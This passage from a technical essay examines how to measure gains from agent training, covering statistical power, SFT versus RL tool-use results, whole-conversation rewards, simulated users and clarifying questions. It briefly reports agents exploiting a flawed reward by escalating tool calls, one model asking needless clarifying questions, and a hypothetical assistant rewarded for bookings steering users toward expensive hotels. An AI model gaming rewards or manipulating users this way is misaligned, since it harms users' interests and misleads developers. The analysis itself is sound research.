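A positive contrast also doesn't prove that the model learned to plan. Suppose success on a task of $n$ steps is again $p^n$, and training raises $p$ from 99 to 99.5 percent. Success then rises by about 5 points on 10-step tasks and 24 points on 100-step tasks. The contrast is 19 points even though the model learned nothing specific to long tasks. Maria would still benefit, but a developer who says that training taught the model to plan has to show that long tasks improved by more than the higher success rate per step would explain. If success is $p^n$, $\ln T / \ln C$ is the same at every length, so a lower ratio on long tasks would be evidence of a gain beyond better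 individual steps. In the table above, the ratio is 0.70 for short tasks and 0.58 for long ones.

### How many tasks and runs are enough?

Running both arms on the same tasks makes the comparison much more sensitive, because a hard task then lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 problems and two models that each solve about half. To be statistically significant, a difference has to reach 11 points if the analysis compares only the overall scores, 8 points if it compares the models problem by problem, and only 2 to 4 points if it also averages over repeated attempts.

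In another of Wang's examples, two training runs start from the same checkpoint, and one stays ahead of the other on 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis can't distinguish the lead from chance. Pairing the results by task puts the lead at 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five successive checkpoints raises it to 3.5. That is strong evidence that the two models differ, but much weaker evidence that one training recipe is better, because two runs of the same recipe might also differ.

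For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where one agent passed and the other failed. If the training made no difference, each agent should pass about half of those tasks.

Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, and neither are several conversations with one person. Let $m$ be the number of conversations per task (or per person) and $\rho$ the correlation between two results from the same one. To get the effective number of conversations, divide the actual number by the design effect:

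$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 200 tasks, five attempts at each and $\rho = 0.6$, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 conversations give about as much precision as 294 independent ones. However many times the same 200 tasks are attempted, the equivalent number cannot exceed $200/0.6 \approx 333$. In a paired comparison, $\rho$ is the correlation between differences on the same task, which is often far lower because pairing removes most of the effect of the task's difficulty. The noise figures in Wang's software example imply a $\rho$ of about 0.03, so repeated attempts were nearly as good as new tasks. A trial in which several people attempt each task, and each person attempts several, has to allow for clustering by both task and person.

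Average success also leaves out consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench to measure the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeded $c$ times in $n$ attempts, the estimate for that task is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. For six successes in eight attempts and $k = 4$, the estimate is $15/70$, or 21 percent. The obvious shortcut, $(6/8)^4$, gives 32 percent and is too high on average. Two agents can both average 50 percent and differ greatly on this measure. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass^4 is 50 percent. If the other solves every task half of the time, its pass^4 is about 6 percent. Training could therefore make an agent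 more dependable without changing its average.

The long-minus-short contrast needs a large experiment, because it combines the noise of four success rates. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a contrast $d$ with success rates near $p$, each of the four groups needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{31\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent conversations. With success rates around 50 percent and a contrast of 10 points, that is about 780 per group, or 3,100 in total. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing roughly halves this, to 390 long and 390 short tasks that each arm attempts once. A developer with fewer tasks could use 170 of each length and have each arm attempt them five times. If $\rho$ is 0.3, this is about as precise, but it takes 3,400 conversations instead of 1,560.

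These figures treat each arm as one fixed model. Suppose each arm's result also varies between training runs of the same recipe, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per arm, this variation alone gives the contrast a standard error of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points. Detecting a 10-point contrast with 80 percent probability requires a total standard error of at most 3.6 points, so no number of conversations would be enough. Three runs per arm would reduce the standard error from this variation to 2.4 points.

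### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

No published comparison meets all of these conditions, but several come close enough to be informative. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a model for business software that they built from the open model Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of whether models call the right tools with the right inputs, the original model scored 54.12, the fine-tuned version 53.25 and the reinforcement-learning version 59.50.

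These scores are consistent with a test of 800 tasks, for which Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gain from reinforcement learning is about three standard errors. The loss from fine-tuning is about half of one, so it may be due to chance. If the test's four categories reuse the same scenarios and their results correlate at 0.2, the gain is only 2.4 standard errors.

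The comparison provides little evidence about fine-tuning in general, because Chen, Niu and colleagues deliberately used a tiny learning rate to preserve what the model had already learned, and the two versions were trained on different material. Their starting model had also already been trained with reinforcement learning, and they caution that the result might be different without it. On τ²-Bench, fine-tuning scored slightly higher, 70.04 against 69.41.

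Customers don't use the version with the best multi-turn score. A second round of reinforcement learning on Salesforce's own kinds of task lowered that score to 57.50, and compressing the model to make it cheaper to run lowered it to 53.50, just below where it started. On a human-labelled set of the company's tool calls, the second round raised full success from 82.5 to 84.2 percent. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute the gain to the new data, because everything else about the recipe stayed the same. But the second round also added more training, and to rule that out as the cause, they would have had to train for just as long on the old data.

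On CRMAgentBench, a set of 97 multi-turn business tasks, the deployed model, Koa, solved 84 and the original solved 77. If Koa solved seven tasks that the original failed and failed none that the original solved, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If Koa solved 17 that the original failed and failed 10 that the original solved, the p-value is about 0.25. The totals alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

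Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* They trained six sizes of Qwen3 on three public datasets and a mixture of them, used identical prompts, and removed near-duplicates, which made up more than half of one dataset, before setting test items aside. Fine-tuning did best in 15 of 18 settings where the training and test items came from the same dataset.

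When the training and test examples came from different datasets, reinforcement learning did best in 29 of 54 settings, with an average lead over fine-tuning of less than one point. But 18 of those settings used the mixture, which included examples from the test's own source. Reinforcement learning did best in 25 of the other 36, though its average lead was still only 1.4 points because it occasionally lost by very large margins. The 36 settings are also far from independent, since they involve one model family and three test sets.

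The choice of training data often mattered more than the method. Fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter model on one dataset lowered its score on another from 68.1 to 43.5 percent. Laskar and colleagues didn't give the methods equal compute, and reinforcement learning used substantially more per example. The tests check whether a model reproduces the reference tool calls for a single request or turn, so they show little about whether an agent could keep Maria's plan coherent over five evenings.

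### Comparing one stage with the next

*ASTRA* (2026) describes a system that first fine-tunes an agent on multi-turn tool use and then applies reinforcement learning to whole runs. The paper reports BFCL scores for each stage. In BFCL's "missing tool" category, the agent lacks a tool it needs, and in the "long context" category, it has much more text to read.

| Model | Basic | Missing tool | Long context |
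|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, original | 54.0 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| 14B, after fine-tuning | 67.5 | 25.5 | 53.0 |
| 14B, after reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| 32B, original | 56.0 | 52.5 | 43.0 |
| 32B, after fine-tuning | 67.0 | 40.0 | 55.5 |
| 32B, after reinforcement learning | 76.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

Fine-tuning made both models better at the basic tasks and worse at coping with a missing tool. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss. The changes are too large to be explained by which tasks happened to be sampled, and they matter to someone like Maria, whose assistant should notice when it has no way to book a ferry, rather than improvise.

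The basic and long-context columns allow a rough version of the long-minus-short contrast. From the original model to the final one, the contrast is 2.5 points for the 14B model and 3.0 points for the 32B model, and neither is distinguishable from zero. *ASTRA* also gives a second set of scores for the same untrained 32B model, 59.0 on basic tasks and 51.5 on long context, which changes the 32B contrast to −2.5. Long context is also an imperfect measure of long tasks, since extra text doesn't necessarily mean more steps.

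Extra tokens can't explain the 14B model's overall gain, because it used 1,097 tokens per subtask before training and 899 afterwards. They could explain part of the gain from reinforcement learning, because the model used only 686 after fine-tuning, before that stage began. The training didn't improve the model at everything, since its mathematics scores barely changed. But *ASTRA* doesn't include a version that was fine-tuned for longer instead of being trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing the stages can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of additional training.

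Its reward experiments are better causal evidence because they changed only the reward. When the reward was based only on the number of subtasks solved, the agent made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. When it was based only on subtasks solved per call, the agent made too few calls, and training collapsed again. Training stayed stable when the reward combined both measures.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer. Fine-tuning on long tasks raised their partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of extended computer work, by 16.7, 20.7 and 33.0 points for the small, medium and large models. These are large gains on a relevant test, but this study also lacks an arm with equal fine-tuning on short tasks, which would show how much of the gains comes from the length of the training examples.

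Open models allow outsiders to make such comparisons themselves. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several families with public checkpoints for separate stages, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Ettinger and colleagues published these scores for the OLMo 3 models that answer without lengthy reasoning:

| Test | Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
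|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7B | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| MATH | 32B | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| BFCL, all parts | 7B | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| BFCL, all parts | 32B | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |

The later stages greatly improved mathematics but barely improved tool use, so inferring better agents from the mathematics scores would have been a mistake.

Still, comparing two neighbouring checkpoints doesn't capture the full effect of a training stage. During preference training, Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred answers could be than the rejected ones. This lowered some scores at that stage but led to a better model after reinforcement learning, so a comparison that stopped at preference training would have made a useful change look harmful. Researchers can also credit a stage with an improvement that better data would have produced earlier. *Stick to What You Know* (2026)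 reports that fine-tuning the 7B base model on data matched to its existing knowledge made it more factually accurate than any released OLMo 3 checkpoint in the comparison, including the one after reinforcement learning.

Results from one model may not hold for another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrows the range of text that OLMo 2 is likely to produce. Fine-tuning had the larger effect in the 7B model and preference training in the 13B model. Stages with the same name can also differ between models. For three of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), fine-tuning came after reinforcement learning instead of before it. A general claim about a stage therefore needs evidence from several model families. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, uses a base, a fine-tuned and an aligned checkpoint from each of seven families. For a general claim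 about preference training, its sample size is seven, however many conversations each model has.

### Where in a task the training helps

An agent's early actions determine the situation that it faces later, so a higher final score may come from a better start or a better finish. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, separated the two by letting one checkpoint begin a task and another complete it. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark much like Maria's problem, a fine-tuned checkpoint might collect the information and a reinforcement-learning checkpoint write the plan, or the other way round. If $J(W,R)$ is the success rate when $W$ begins and $R$ finishes, the interaction is

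$$I = \big[J(\text{RL},\text{RL}) - J(\text{RL},\text{SFT})\big] - \big[J(\text{SFT},\text{RL}) - J(\text{SFT},\text{SFT})\big].$$

Switching from the fine-tuned checkpoint to the reinforcement learning (RL) checkpoint to finish a task helped more when the RL checkpoint had also begun it. This was true for all three model sizes on TravelPlanner and for both sets of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the RL checkpoint came within two actions of success about six times as often as the fine-tuned one. It was also better at finishing from identical positions, so it had improved at both getting close to success and finishing.

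When Liu and Qian analysed only the runs that got within two actions of success, the estimated interaction changed direction and became very uncertain. The weaker checkpoint may get that far mainly on easy tasks, which would make the two groups of runs hard to compare. A fair test has to count every task an agent starts. Liu and Qian repeated the agents' runs but not the training, so their results show how these particular checkpoints differ, but not how reliably the training recipe produces such a difference.

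### How much of this is alignment training?

All of these methods count as alignment training under the broad definition. Some developers use the word "alignment" just as broadly. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) calls the product of fine-tuning, distillation and several kinds of reinforcement learning an "aligned agent". Others use the word more narrowly. *Apertus 1.5* applies it to preference training and to a final stage that trains the model to follow a charter. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback until the end, to improve qualities that no program can check.

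The clearest gains in tool use came from task rewards. Laskar and colleagues rewarded matches with a reference call, and *ASTRA* rewarded solved subtasks. In most of Koa's practice conversations, the reward was the share of a simulated customer's questions that a language model marked as resolved. None of these rewards came from a person judging whether the agent had helped. The comparisons are decent evidence that reinforcement learning on task rewards can make agents better at multi-turn tool use, but they don't test whether learning from human preferences does.

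There is less evidence on preference training, and it is less encouraging. Preference training added 0.7 and 1.6 points to the two OLMo 3 models' BFCL scores. The charter stage in *Apertus 1.5* raised agreement with the charter by 9.9 points and AlpacaEval, a test of single replies, by 10.0, but changed the other scores by only a few points. The small gains may reflect the training data more than the method. Only about 10,000 of the 260,000 prompts in OLMo 3's preference data came from the multi-turn conversations that Ettinger and colleagues created, and the two conversations in each of those pairs differed only in the last reply.

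## Does training on whole conversations work better than training on single replies?

A model trained only by comparing conversations that differ in their last reply can't learn that asking a question now may lead to a better result three turns later. Several research teams have therefore trained models on the outcome of the whole conversation. In simulation, this usually works better than training on single replies, though sometimes by only a few points. There is much less evidence from studies with people.

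### Scoring a reply by where it leads

When Maria makes her first request, the assistant can send an itinerary or ask who is travelling. The better choice is the one that leads to the higher $R^*$, the reward for the whole conversation, but the conversation isn't finished yet. In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues deal with this by averaging $R^*$ over the ways the conversation might continue. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation, the reply's reward is

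$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

Nobody can write down the distribution of continuations, so they sample from it. A language model that knows $g$ plays the user, the assistant answers, and after at most $w$ further turns the software scores the result. With $n$ simulated continuations, the estimate is

$$\text{MR} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^*(h, m, f_i \mid g).$$

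The limit $w$ reduces computation, but a reply then earns credit only for benefits that appear within $w$ turns. Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$ as the best compromise. This limit lets training reward a question about how far Maria's father can walk, but not a note that becomes useful on the fourth evening.

The conversation score has three parts:

$$R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + J.$$

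$S$ measures task success by comparing the final result with a reference solution. The second term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, with $\lambda$ setting how severely. $J$ is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement. In an invented example, conversations that continue from the itinerary average 0.4 for success, 0.5 for the penalty and 0.5 for the judge's score, for a total of 0.4. Those that continue from the question average 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, for a total of 1.2. Training would then favor the question, even though scoring that reply alone for task success would give it zero because it contains no itinerary.

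Wu and colleagues give a real example of this. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied complete code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other first asked what the user preferred. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. An immediate test of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the scoring looked two or three turns ahead, the question scored clearly higher.

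### CollabLLM's results in simulation

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to help a simulated user recreate a published article, write code, or solve a hard mathematics problem. They used the reward to select examples for fine-tuning and pairs for DPO. They then continued training two versions on fresh simulated conversations, one with DPO and one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they tested the original model with and without a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. In the table, BLEU measures how closely the wording of the recreated article matches the original.

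| Version | Article (BLEU) | Code passing its tests (%) | Mathematics correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Original model with the prompt | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| DPO on stored conversations | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| PPO on fresh conversations | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO on fresh conversations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The headline result, an 18.5 percent improvement in task performance, is the average of the last row's relative gains over the prompted model. Those gains are 5, 18 and 32 percent, or 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Different versions achieved the best code score (14.0, up from 11.0) and the best mathematics score (16.5, up from 12.5), and both versions still failed more than four fifths of the problems.

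The mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 200 problems. On a test that size, a four-point gain is eight problems, or about 1.1 standard errors without pairing the results by problem, so on its own it could easily be chance. But all four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, so the training probably had some effect.

Interactivity scores from an LLM judge rose by 46 percent. This is weaker evidence that the help improved, because the training reward already included a judge's score for similar qualities.

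On the article task, Wu and colleagues directly compared looking one, two or three turns ahead with three rewards for the immediate reply. Looking ahead gave better articles, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than any of the three. One of those three rewards ($w = 0$) had all the same parts as the full reward but did not look ahead, so the advantage over it came from the look-ahead. However, GPT-4o mini played the user in both training and testing, so the assistant may have learned what works on GPT-4o mini.

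The gains also shrank on another model. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) reports a rerun of CollabLLM's training on Gemma-3-4B-IT, using DPO on stored conversations. The article score rose from 32.2 to 33.1, and mathematics stayed at 82.3 percent. In the original experiment, the same kind of training raised both scores by more than four points over the unprompted model. The rerun suggests that the benefit depends on the starting model, but it doesn't refute the original result, because it served as a baseline for a competing method and its test used a different simulated user.

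### The CollabLLM study with people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant first noted rough ideas, then chatted for at least eight turns with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which.

Participants rated their satisfaction 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4 percent less time. Conversations averaged 28 minutes including breaks, so the time saved was about three minutes. About 57 percent of participants rated their CollabLLM document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39 percent for the original model. Ratings of the original model also declined between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose.

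CollabLLM users took 15.6 percent less time than users of the prompted model, which implies that the prompt made people about 6 percent slower than with the original model. The prompt told the model to ask questions but evidently didn't teach it when to ask them. One participant complained that the prompted model asked the same questions over and over.

These results are evidence that CollabLLM's training helped people compared with using the original model, but they don't show that scoring whole conversations was the reason. The original model had no extra practice at writing documents with a user, and that practice might have produced some of the benefit under any sensible reward. A fourth group using a model trained on the same documents with the $w = 0$ reward would have helped separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues tested such a model in simulation but not with people.

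The eight-turn minimum also prevented an assistant from saving time by finishing early, so the trial may understate the time saved. But only the participants judged the documents, and people may rate a text more highly after a pleasant conversation. Half an hour on one document is also much shorter than Maria's five evenings.

### Learning a reply's value from finished conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), the judge compares two complete conversations and picks the better one instead of giving each a numerical score. Such preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case no set of scores fits them. According to *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the training method has the model play against itself and provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. Here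 that means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Researchers tested this on T5, a language model much older than current ones, in simulated lessons where a teacher guides a student through a topic. Training on whole conversations worked clearly better than training on single turns, and training directly on comparisons between conversations worked better than learning a reward first. The judge followed a written definition of effective learning, so the results provide no evidence about human students.

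*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, on the ICLR 2026 program, turns the problem back into training on single replies. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, give a fuller account of the same idea:

1. Deploy the current model and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. Label every reply with the eventual outcome, discounted for delay. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a deal worth 0.8 that closes two turns later gives a label of $0.9^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.65$.
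3. Train a reward model to predict that label from the conversation so far, $s$, and the reply, $a$. Its prediction estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected outcome if the current model $\pi$ handles the rest of the conversation.
4. Run ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning with $Q^\pi$ as the reward, then deploy the new model $\pi'$ and repeat.

This is the same kind of quantity that Wu and colleagues estimate by simulation, but it comes from past conversations. The method works because of a classical result. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected outcome from $s$ under $\pi$, $r_t$ the reward after turn $t$, and $\gamma$ the discount. If the new model's replies have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ in every situation, then

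$$V^{\pi}(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_1 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_2)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 V^{\pi}(s_3)\big] \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}(s_1).$$

The first step uses the new model for one turn and the old model for the rest, which can't lower the expected outcome. Each later step uses the new model for one more turn. A developer can therefore improve whole conversations by training one reply at a time, provided the reward reflects how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. The guarantee requires an exact $Q^\pi$, but a learned one is approximate and becomes less accurate as the new model moves away from the old.

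Jiang and colleagues tested the method in six simulated negotiations, in which both negotiators started as the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their single-turn baseline used the same reinforcement learning algorithm but credited each reply only for what happened immediately afterwards. The scores combine how good the deal was with how quickly the agent reached it.

| Negotiation | Untrained | Immediate credit | Learned value |
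|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

On average, the single-turn baseline improved results about three fifths as much as the learned value did. The learned value did better in five negotiations, but with only three training runs per method, only its advantage in the alliance negotiation is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Looking ahead helped most where several issues were at stake and an agent could trade something of little value to it for something valuable, and hardly mattered in a simple sale.

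In these games, the agent was rewarded for its own share of the deal, so a seller scored more when the buyer paid more. The earlier version of the work also used conversations modelled on sales. Training on the outcome of a conversation helps the user only if the recorded outcome is good for the user. An assistant that a travel agency rewards for bookings, for example, could learn to talk Maria into expensive hotels.

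### Which turn deserves the credit?

When a ten-turn conversation succeeds, simple whole-conversation training rewards all ten turns equally, including the bad ones. *SWEET-RL* (Yifei Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a critic, a second model that has access to the answer and scores each turn.

In the ColBench benchmark, an agent writes a short program or a web page with a simulated partner in at most ten rounds. In the programming tasks, the agent sees a general description, while the partner sees a reference program and answers questions about it. Ten hidden tests then check the result. Llama-3.1-8B solved 6.9 percent of the tasks in a single turn and 22.4 percent when it could ask questions.

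The critic also sees the reference program during training, so it can recognize a question about a detail that will matter. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended better. Training adds up the critic's scores $A$ over the turns of each conversation and lowers

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right).$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the agent's turn, and $c$ is the reference program. Plus and minus mark the better and worse conversations. The formula has the same form as the one that fits a reward model to human preferences, but here the preference applies to a sum over turns. The critic then ranks candidate replies at each turn, and DPO trains the agent on those rankings.

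The agent then solved 40.4 percent of the programming tasks, which matched GPT-4o. It solved 34.4 percent after DPO on whole conversations without a critic, and 28.2 percent after imitating successful conversations. With 1,000 test tasks, the six-point lead over DPO is about 2.8 standard errors, even without pairing the results by task, though that ignores variation between training runs.

When the critic couldn't see the reference program, the agent solved only 31.2 percent, less than with no critic. Turn-by-turn credit helped only when it was accurate, and here the critic needed the answer to be accurate. Maria's holiday has no reference solution. A developer could use a finished plan that some traveller liked as the reference, but that would penalize the assistant for finding a different good plan.

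Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, take the credit from the user's next message instead. Their simulated customer writes a message and also produces a hidden label for what it is doing. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as $+1$. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing one's mind counts as $-1$, and vague replies count as 0. For each task the agent makes several attempts. The credit for a turn is

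$$A = A^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A^{\text{reaction}},$$

where each part measures how far an attempt is above or below the average of its group, in standard deviations.

For example, suppose two of four attempts succeed, so each success scores $+1$ and each failure $-1$. In one of the successful attempts, the customer objects after the second turn, while the customer confirms at that point in the other three. The objection scores about $-1.73$, so the second turn gets $1 - 0.87 = 0.13$ instead of 1, and training barely reinforces it even though the attempt succeeded. The reactions also help when all attempts succeed or all fail, since the outcome then gives no signal. This happened in 39 percent of the groups for the smaller model and 31 percent for the larger.

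The comparison is unusually well controlled because both versions of each model had the same starting checkpoint, training data, simulated customer and optimizer, and differed only in how credit was assigned during training. The average success rate over nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family, with three training runs per version, rose from 34.7 to 40.6 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5 to 52.7 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

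Most of that gain came from the two telecom sets. On the seven others, the average rose by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger. Telecom customers have to change settings on their own phones, so their next message often shows whether the agent's advice worked. In one pair of checkpoints of the larger model, the agent with reaction credit solved 73 telecom tasks from τ²-Bench that the other failed. The other agent reached its error limit in 68 of them. In one conversation, it kept trying to call tools that only the customer could use.

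Zhao and colleagues also trained the smaller model with scrambled reactions. It averaged 32.7 percent with random labels and 33.9 percent with reactions shifted by one turn, compared with 34.7 percent with outcomes alone and 39.4 percent with correctly placed reactions. Each figure comes from one training run, but the pattern is good evidence that the content of the reactions mattered.

The labels would sometimes be wrong about a conversation with Maria. Her decision to drop Seville after learning how long the train takes would count against the assistant, while happily confirming a hotel on the wrong dates would count in its favor. In travel planning tasks from another benchmark, Co-Gym, agents with reaction credit delivered a finished plan less often than agents without it, though the difference is only one or two tasks.

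### The choice of simulated user

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* includes a mathematical limit on the damage that an unrealistic simulated user can do. Let $\delta_i$ measure how much the simulated user's behavior at turn $i$ differs from a real one's, $H$ the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per turn, and $J$ the agent's expected total reward. Then

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

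An early error counts most because it affects every later turn. If $\delta$ is the same at every turn, the limit is $15\,\delta R_{\max}$ for five turns and $55\,\delta R_{\max}$ for ten, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. This assumes a reward at every turn, but the study's own training gives one reward, at the end. The same proof then gives a smaller limit of $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$, which is $5\,\delta R_{\max}$ for five turns and $10\,\delta R_{\max}$ for ten. Both limits are worst cases and don't predict the actual loss.

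The experiments compare training on replies to recorded conversations with training on live ones, using the article and mathematics tasks from CollabLLM:

| Training of Gemma-3-4B-IT | Article (BLEU) | Mathematics correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Replies to recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Live conversations, user model with instructions only | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Live conversations, fine-tuned user model | 34.6 | 91.5 |

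Training on live conversations improved the assistant's results in mathematics with either simulated user. On articles, training with the user model that had only instructions made the assistant worse than before, while training with the fine-tuned user model worked about as well as training on recorded conversations, given the variation between runs. So whole-conversation training can do harm when the simulated user is a poor match. However, the "human" conversations used to fine-tune the user model came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, which also played the user in the test. The experiment therefore shows that training with a user like the one in the test helps, but it doesn't show that either user is like a person.

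Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects training, in a study with 283 people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations of up to five rounds, with the same judges and reinforcement learning algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

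Training with the first simulated user raised the assistant's training reward, but people showed no clear preference for the result, choosing it over the untrained assistant 51 percent of the time, with a margin of error of four points. They preferred the assistant trained with the second simulated user to the untrained one 58 percent of the time, and to the one trained with the first simulated user 57 percent of the time. On a separate benchmark, the second assistant's advantage over the first was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and there was no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Using a larger model as the first simulated user didn't help, but using a larger fine-tuned model as the simulated user did.

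CollabLLM's simulated user also had only instructions, so it is a little surprising that CollabLLM helped people. This may be because its reward compared the final result with a reference, and an overly agreeable simulated user can't inflate that score as easily as a judge's opinion. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the reward came entirely from LLM judges. Testing this explanation would require varying both the reward and the simulated user.

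Of the systems discussed here, only CollabLLM and the assistants of Suh and colleagues were tested with people. The agents trained with whole-conversation preferences, a learned value, SWEET-RL, calibrated users or reaction credit had simulated partners even in the final test. Neither study with people compared whole-conversation training with equal training on single replies, so it is plausible but unproven that whole-conversation training works better for people.

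### When the assistant asks too much

An assistant that learns to ask questions in one setting may also start asking them where they aren't needed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this in a large open-weight model built for coding and agent work. In part of its training, Beam helped simulated users with tasks such as customer service, and those users didn't always give all the information at the start. Afterwards, Beam also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

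Reflection AI fixed this by adding two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalized unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions. The other penalized withholding content, such as by asking for clarification when the model should have answered. Reflection AI checked each type of flag the graders raised against human labels and gave more weight to the types that were usually right. It then multiplied the original reward by a factor from each grader, so a reply that would have earned 0.8 would earn 0.56 if the factors were 0.7 and 1.0.

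The needless questions became less frequent, but that would also happen if the model asked fewer questions of every kind, including useful ones. This part of the training made that a real risk because Reflection AI had shortened each conversation to the user's first message, so the graders judged a question without seeing what its answer would have led to. A grader could easily flag a useful question as needless, such as the one about how far Maria's group can walk.

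To catch both problems, a test needs two versions of each request, one missing an important detail and one complete, and should report how often the assistant asks for clarification on each. Wu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model asked for clarification.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
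|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8 | 27.7 |

Compared with the model it started from, CollabLLM asked for clarification far more often when a question was ambiguous, but it also asked nearly three times as often when the question was clear. If failing to ask and asking needlessly are equally bad, the training improved its choices about when to ask only where at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

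The two mistakes are rarely equally bad, though. A question is worth asking if

$$p\,L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer changes the plan, $L$ is the time a wrong guess would cost the user, and $c$ is the time it takes to answer. If there is a 30 percent chance that someone in Maria's group can't walk far, and discovering this later would cost her three hours, the question saves her 54 minutes on average and takes perhaps one minute to answer. Asking again on the fourth evening saves nothing, because she has already answered.

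Researchers can estimate the benefit of asking a question directly by replaying a conversation from the same point, once with the question and once with an immediate answer, and comparing the results and the user's time. They should include kinds of requests that were not in the training, because Beam's needless questions appeared there. They should also count separately any question that the user has already answered.

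## What can failure analysis show that a success rate cannot?

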